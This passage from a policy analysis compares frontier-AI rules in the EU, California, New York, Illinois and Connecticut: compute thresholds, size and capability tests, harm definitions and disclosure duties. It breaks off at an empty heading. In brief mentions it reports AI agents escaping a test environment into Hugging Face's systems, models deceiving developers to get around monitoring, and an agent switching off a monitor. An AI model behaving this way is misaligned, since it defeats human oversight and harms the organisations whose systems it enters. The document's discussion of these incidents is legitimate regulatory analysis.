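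Oddly, the EU rule can become stricter for modifiers when the original developer keeps its compute total secret. If someone modifying a systemic-risk model doesn't know that total and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For Developer A's model, that is about one-fourteenth of the ordinary threshold. Developer A can therefore ease or tighten the rule for its customers by deciding whether to publish that total.

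Few companies will meet either version soon. The Commission accepts this in its *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. That protects thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary uses. But the rule rests on the doubtful assumption that a small amount of training makes a small difference to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A company that spent that 1% teaching a model about pathogens could make it much more dangerous while staying far below a third.

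### How many models are over each line

Nobody has a complete count because many developers no longer publish the inputs to the formula. Epoch AI, whose figures most people use, estimates some totals from parameters and data, or from hardware. Where it has neither, it infers them from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

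Epoch AI's count of models above the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has grown quickly. An early survey found 81 models above it and 86 more that might be. By the time the Commission published its guidelines, The Stack reported, there were at least 201 above it and another 126 that might be. At 10^25, Epoch lists 33 models and cannot rule out 22 more, but the list stops at models from mid-2025, so these figures are now a minimum. Only two of the 33 are estimated to exceed 10^26. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The largest run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

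Only forecasts are available for the present and the near future. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the industry's total computing power, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90% interval in brackets.

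| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a similar median of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The agreement is a little less reassuring because both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database. Kumar and Manning's method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but the intervals were wide.

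These figures count models worldwide, including some that no one sells in Europe or California. A regulator also deals with companies, which often have several models each. Even so, an office that can properly supervise 24 models may not manage 81, and under a fixed threshold it would have about two years to grow.

### The case against, and the evidence since

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. In their view, a threshold should be used only to identify which models deserve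 a closer look, and the developer's obligations should then depend on tests of the model itself. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

Since then there has been a good deal of evidence on the question, and much of it supports Hooker on the facts.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to sixfold a year. At the lower rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP when California adopted its law in September 2025 would take a ninth as much computation two years later.

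| Years after the law | FLOP needed to match a 10^26 model, at 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a newcomer two years from now could match Developer A's present model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duties as a frontier developer in California. The run would cost about $11 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. With a sixfold annual fall, the newcomer would need only 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would also be under the European threshold. These estimates mostly concern general performance, though, and it's not obvious that the compute a model needs to be able to help with a weapon falls at the same rate.

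In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Suppose Developer A trains a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which were generated by its own larger model. The training takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the synthetic text takes another 4 × 10^24, at 2 operations per parameter per token. The total of 8.8 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold because the guidelines leave out the 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the larger model. This omission matters more when a different company does the distilling, because when one company owns both models, the law already covers the larger one and the company has had to study its risks.

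**Computation at answering time.** Developer A's model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a plain answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14. If the model first reasons for a million tokens, it uses 2,000 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total stays the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Older models stop improving after a while, and a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. The cost also deters most users, but a well-funded group could still pay it. The practice is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

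Counting the computation used to run a model would be difficult, because the total would depend on what each customer does with the model after release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests instead adding a second, lower training threshold to cover some smaller systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reportedly took less computation to train than the less capable GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both claims are right, OpenAI's best model that summer was below the line that California wrote into law in September. But Epoch's estimate comes from test scores, and an error of 2.2 times would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26, above that line, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators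 did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. One suspected reason is that it lacked algorithmic improvements that competitors had found through heavy spending on experiments. Under the EU guidelines, most compute used for such experiments doesn't count towards the threshold.

Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would become outdated, and Heim and Koessler were too confident that the change would be slow. Training compute is now a poor guide to which of two leading models is more capable. But it still works well as a first filter, which only has to separate the leading models from the thousands that used a hundredth or a thousandth as much compute. The 10^25 threshold would very probably have covered GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, whereas California's covers only some of them.

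This suggests setting the threshold well below the frontier and keeping the duties at that level light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument. If a threshold only obliges companies to register a model with the government, setting it too low means that a few of them do unnecessary paperwork. A rule that restricts what a company may release needs a much better measure. The EU's systemic-risk tier falls between these two. It requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, so including a harmless model matters more than it would under a registration rule.

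### Keeping the threshold up to date

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is meant to catch. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given danger needs less computation every year, while rising budgets are a reason to raise it, because more models cross it and some of them will turn out to be harmless. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses. If a model of a certain ability can contribute to such a disaster today, an equally able model can probably do so in 2028, however ordinary it has become, unless society's defenses have improved. On that reasoning, California should lower its threshold over time. The EU defines its top tier by capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". For that purpose, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models change.

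Kumar and Manning studied a threshold that would do this automatically by covering every new model that used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number a regulator could plan for. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and Developers A and B would both be above it. However, a rival's much larger training run could immediately release a company from its duties, even though the company's own model was no less dangerous.

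The mildest remedy is regular review. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit the technology. The department cannot change them itself, so each update needs a new statute. At 3x a year, a delay of one legislative session leaves the threshold out of date by a factor of about three.

A legislature can instead delegate the power to amend the threshold. SB 1047 would have let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute threshold from 2027, with a separate test of $100 million in training costs. In the EU, *Article 51* of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure and add other indicators by *delegated act*, which does not require a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that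 France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to relieve their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have also supported a revision. France has an interest in the change because a threshold of 10^26 would exclude two models from the French company Mistral, which Epoch lists at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission has the power to update the threshold, but in April 2026, four months before it could start to enforce these rules, it had still not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. There is a good reason to hesitate, since a training run takes months to plan and companies want to know which rules will apply at the end of it.

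The EU Act also makes its threshold a rebuttable presumption. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using test results or, before training is complete, forecasts of them. The provider must supply the evidence and meet all the tier's duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the tier requires. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Developer B, at more than 12 times the threshold, would need very strong evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A company at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP whose model is two years behind the leaders would have a much better chance.

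A right of rebuttal helps only with harmless models above the threshold. To cover dangerous models below it, the Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. SB 53 makes the threshold part of its definition of a frontier model and allows neither rebuttal nor designation. The newcomer that matches Developer A's model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore stay outside the frontier rules until the legislature changed them.

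## Adding tests of company size and dangerous capability

A compute threshold puts the same duties on a company with $80 million in revenue as on one with $80 billion. It also misses dangerous models trained with little compute and doesn't account for how well a company guards its unreleased models. Legislators therefore add other tests. A test of revenue or spending can exempt small firms, and it can also bring everything a large company does under the law, including internal work. A capability test is meant to catch dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

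A compute threshold alone was enough to exempt small firms while progress came from ever larger main training runs, but Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that this period is ending.

### Revenue and spending

California's revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines an affiliate as any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. If a company with $50 billion in revenue bought Developer B, B would become a large frontier developer even if its model did not change. A minority investment without control would not have this effect. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so if B's sales jumped from $80 million to $900 million during 2027, its duties would not grow until January 2028.

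An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developer B would have been below both thresholds.

A revenue test misses laboratories that sell nothing. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which observers believe is doing large training runs without any revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it, would have covered such a company because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Hochul then had the legislature substitute California's revenue test to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading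 tech states", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Uniformity is a respectable reason for choosing a test, but it is unrelated to danger. The change also narrowed the group of companies with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026. The bill would bring back a spending test, covering companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. It is meant to reach well-funded companies that have no public product yet, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

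In June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a proposal that combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. It would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

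| Size test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: over $500 million revenue | Covered | Basic duties only |
| RAISE Act 2.0: over $1 billion on models in three years | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic: over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on research | Covered if AI brings in over $500 million of its revenue | Not covered |
| Original RAISE Act: over $100 million on training compute | Just covered | Borderline |
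| Michigan: $100 million in the past year, $5 million on one model | Covered | Covered if last year's spending was at least average |

Whether Developer A has duties under Anthropic's test depends on how much of its revenue comes from AI. If $250 million of its $700 million in revenue came from office software without AI, its AI revenue would be $450 million. With that revenue and average spending on models of $400 million a year, A would have no duties under the proposal, even though its model was trained with more than 14 times the required computation.

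Whether Developer B crosses the original RAISE Act's cost threshold depends on how its chips are priced. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, its training run cost $88 million, or about $101 million including reinforcement learning, so a realistic price would probably have put B over the threshold.

Under the laws that passed, B is exempt from most of the duties. California's SB 53 requires it to publish basic facts about its model, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, to report critical safety incidents, and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. B doesn't have to write a safety framework, publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, or tell the state about risks from using the model internally. SB 53 also doesn't require B to find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon. In the EU, however, the systemic-risk tier has no size test, and both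 companies are in it.

A company like B can afford the paperwork, so the usual defense of the exemption, that small firms cannot, is weak in its case. Investors have given it enough money to spend $300 million on models in three years, and even if a safety framework cost $2 million, that would be less than 1% of the total. A better defense is that a company with low revenue probably has fewer users, and so fewer chances for accident or misuse, and that a regulator with a small staff should look at the biggest companies first. But having fewer users does little to prevent theft of the model, or to stop a single customer who wants to make a pathogen.

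### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that company size should be the main test, not a supplement to compute. Its sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then apply to a covered company's activities as a whole.

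Part of their case is that nobody can define training compute well enough for a statute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it's unclear whether the repeated work should count. A model that kept learning from its users might never finish training, so its total would grow for as long as it was on sale. And if a covered model produces a better neural network design, which the company then uses to train a new model cheaply, someone has to decide whether the new model is covered too. These questions can be answered, but states may answer them differently.

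The more important part is about risks that no rule about individual models can reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

- A company guards a valuable training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models.
- An employee sabotages the systems that the company relies on for safety.
- A developer runs hundreds of small models together, each too small to be covered.
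- A company has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has the knowledge. Neither is very dangerous alone.

They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug manufacturers. It makes sense to approve drugs one by one because nothing a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory usually makes that drug more dangerous. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, and American law regulates banks largely as institutions. A widely used AI service is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring for new attacks.

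Company-based rules also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, and developers update their models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require companies to report at fixed intervals on any major new capability in anything they are training, storing or running, and to file extra reports for major decisions in between.

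Events in 2026 support the case for looking inside companies. In July, according to StateScoop, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The harm occurred before any release and came from many agents acting together. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations sent the Senate a letter that cited the summer's incidents and asked for models to be examined before companies use them internally as well as before release (ARI, 2026).

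One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. SB 53's affiliate rule similarly combines the revenue of companies under common control.

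They find it harder to deal with dangerous models from companies that spend little. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders would not be enough. They admit they don't have a very good answer to this, but maintain that the biggest developers would still need rules of their own.

Another problem with their sample threshold is that it would cover Developer A only if the company had spent more than five-sixths of its three-year total in a single year. A legislature could choose a lower figure, but any fixed sum goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based test to need fewer updates because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. They are probably right about the companies, but what a given budget can buy may change quickly. If computation per dollar doubles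 every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, $1 million of training two years from now will achieve what $18 million achieves today. A spending threshold would therefore need revision at least as often as a compute threshold does.

A more recent proposal in Lawfare would put all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that a federal agency supervises and whose rules have the force of law. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that the body would stifle development. The proposal would also need to define a frontier developer, so it doesn't solve the problem of where to draw the line.

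The best part of the company-based argument is about what the duties should cover, and a law can adopt it without a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call a compute trigger combined with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already partly does this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal use, the security of unreleased models and the company's governance.

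### Tests of dangerous capability

The EU has the most developed legal test that looks beyond compute and money. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model as systemic-risk, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
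- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how easily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the evaluation results measure capability directly; the other criteria are proxies for it or measure how many people a failure could affect. The list would let the Commission act on a model like Developer A's 40-billion-parameter distilled model, which is below the compute threshold. But somebody has to notice the model first. The developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to estimate whether the model is dangerous and tell the Commission, so a designation may come long after release. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

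The original RAISE Act had a more mechanical test for distillation. Its definition of a frontier model also included any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million (Touma, 2026, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*). Training Developer A's distilled model would have cost about $3.4 million, but the total would be $6.2 million if the cost of generating the synthetic text counted. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute overall, so a startup that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have been exempt. The final law defines a frontier model by the 10^26 figure (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

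No American frontier law in force sets its own capability threshold. SB 53 leaves each large developer to set thresholds in its own framework. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop a definition based on capabilities. Anthropic also suggests in its proposal that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

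The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create new ones. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal. Anthropic has separate levels for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

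In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). A compute threshold cannot distinguish models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Two models trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP have the same status in California even if one writes mediocre code and the other can hack into a bank. The designation also identified the field in which the model was dangerous, which helps a developer decide what to restrict. Axios reported on the day of the Astra announcement that OpenAI had decided to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

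But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged the results and chose the safeguards. It began releasing Astra two days after the designation. The safeguards may have been good enough, but California's law did not require a regulator to agree. The self-assessment led to an inconvenient result, which is some evidence that self-assessment can work, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because a developer may also benefit from telling customers how powerful its model is.

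Other cases are closer. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. An assessor with no product to sell might have reached a different conclusion from the same tests. A developer can also change the levels, since SB 53 only requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding standards, but it describes a real gap in the law.

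A capability threshold written into law would solve some of these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a company comes under the law only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look. The law can avoid this by using training compute or spending to determine who has to test their models, and the results to determine who has further duties. Developer B would then have to test its model because it used 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP to train it. If the tests found nothing alarming, B could keep its lighter treatment. If they found that the model was as skilled at hacking as Astra, B would have the further duties despite its $80 million revenue. This is a better way to spare small firms than a revenue test because it spares only those whose models appear safe, though it depends on tests that outsiders can trust.

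### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A developer that tests for catastrophic risk needs to know which harms count as catastrophic. The main American texts set different numerical thresholds, and OpenAI's framework sets a far higher one.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties | Over $500 million |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
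| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so an accident that seriously injures 51 people qualifies and one that kills 50 does not. The damage must be to property, which can be intangible, but a fall in share prices doesn't count, according to the Assembly committee. A cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of equipment and took $5 billion off a company's market value would therefore not qualify. An attack on 40 hospitals that cost each of them $100 million might not qualify either, if a court treated it as 40 incidents.

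The harm must also involve a frontier model. If Developer A's distilled model helped someone kill 500 people, ten times the figure in the statute, the definition would not apply because the model would be below 10^26 FLOP. New York's final text also makes the definition of catastrophic risk partly circular, because a model that evades control counts only if it does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

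How directly the model must cause the harm may matter more than the number of victims. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that under the original RAISE Act, the harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, those activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it otherwise. California's bill requires only that the model would "materially contribute". Suppose a model helps a terrorist group with one difficult step out of six in making a weapon. The developer could plausibly deny that the attack was a probable consequence of its work, but would find it harder to deny a material contribution.

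The line can seem arbitrary. None of the 16 findings at the start of SB 53 explains the choice of 50 people or a billion dollars, and New York halved its casualty figure when it brought its law closer to California's. California's two figures are at least roughly consistent with each other. A billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million each, while the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. But that comparison ignores injuries, and it doesn't explain why the line should be at 50 people instead of 10 or 500.

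The exact number hardly matters for a safety framework, because no developer can predict whether a failure would kill 49 people or 51, and the precautions would be the same. It matters much more when a government power depends on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the same two figures. The law firm adds that no incident disclosed so far has caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. The government could still cite a smaller incident as evidence of a larger risk, but it would have to convince a judge that the next one could be that much worse.

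## What state transparency laws make developers disclose

American states have mostly required the developers covered by their AI laws to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some of what they know about their models' dangers and to send other information about those dangers to the state in confidence. New York and Illinois have copied most of that law, while Connecticut has copied only its whistleblower protection.

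### The case for "trust but verify"

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for regulation based on evidence of what AI systems can do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. His request led to the expert report behind SB 53, in which Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that government bodies can check it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes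 the law as a way to prepare for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

A legislature that wanted to ban any model that gives too much help with pathogens would have to name a test and a failing score, and today it would be guessing at both. If several companies publish which tests they ran, what the models scored, which safeguards they added and any safeguard failures, the legislature can later see which tests gave a useful warning. This only works if the disclosures are detailed enough to compare.

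SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments, and it keeps incident reports confidential. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the experts' ideas could have led to published results from internal red-teaming (in which staff try to make a model misbehave) and a public incident registry like those in aviation.

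### California's duties, one by one

The table sets out what SB 53 requires of Developer B, a frontier developer, and of Developer A, a large one.

| Duty | Developer B | Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it, review it every year |
| Report at each release | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Risk from internal use | None | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
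| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Honesty | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, and none about compliance with its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | The same, and an anonymous internal channel |

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires Developer A's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards for a model that reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the company's response to incidents. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, and that wording allows brief descriptions.

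Developer B's release report needs only seven facts: the company's web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Most product pages contain these. Developer A must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. A substantial modification requires a new report. The company decides which modifications are substantial, but its framework must explain how it decides.

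Suppose Developer A finishes a model in March, uses it for nine months to write its own software and releases it in December. The public gets no release report until December. In the meantime, A must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A must do this every three months unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule". Only officials who need the information may see these summaries.

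SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require routine inspection of the originals, so people outside the company usually won't know whether a redaction was justified.

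The incident duty applies to both companies. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

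Only the last of these incidents can happen without anyone being harmed. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office does not have to review them. Developer B has the same deadlines as Developer A, although SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

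These duties all rely on what the company says about itself, so whistleblower rules matter. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee reasonably believes that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on frontier AI, the company may not punish the employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. In a lawsuit, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Developer A must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to its directors and officers every quarter,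 except that a report is not shown to anyone it accuses.

The whistleblower rules cover more models than the reporting rules. They apply to dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including models below 10^26 FLOP. A safety engineer at Developer A would be protected in warning the attorney general about its 40-billion-parameter distilled model, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident with that model. An engineer on the data team who gave the same warning would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because safety is not part of that engineer's job.

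### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state bills show signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The bills differ mainly in their deadlines for reporting incidents and in which offices receive the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
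| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 | No |
| Release report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No duty |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
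| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| State's first summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. If a developer sees that an agent has switched off a monitor, then takes three weeks to decide whether the event meets the definition, it can argue that the 15 days began only after that decision. Under the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A developer in New York or Illinois would have trouble justifying the three-week delay.

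New York also requires more of a framework. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, so a court could find that a page of generalities doesn't comply. The new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's definitions, but legislators removed that provision.

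New York and Illinois each require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners (those with at least 5%, if it is privately held) and contacts for officials. The developers also share the cost of running the scheme. This requirement resembles a license in form, but the statement contains nothing about the model's safety, and neither text has a procedure for refusing a statement.

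The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. That would make it easier for researchers to compare companies. The timetable is a little odd, because a large developer's release report must summarize the assessments made under its framework from January 2027, but Illinois does not require the framework until 2028. In practice, the companies will already have written one for California.

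Connecticut's law requires no public disclosure from frontier developers, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*. It forbids retaliation against employees who report concerns and requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The definitions in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) are narrower than California's. A model that evades its developer's control does not count as a catastrophic risk in itself, and a cyberattack must impair data or a system as well as gain unauthorized access to it. An agent that broke in and copied files without changing anything would fall outside that definition. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protection for employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

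### Two incidents from 2026

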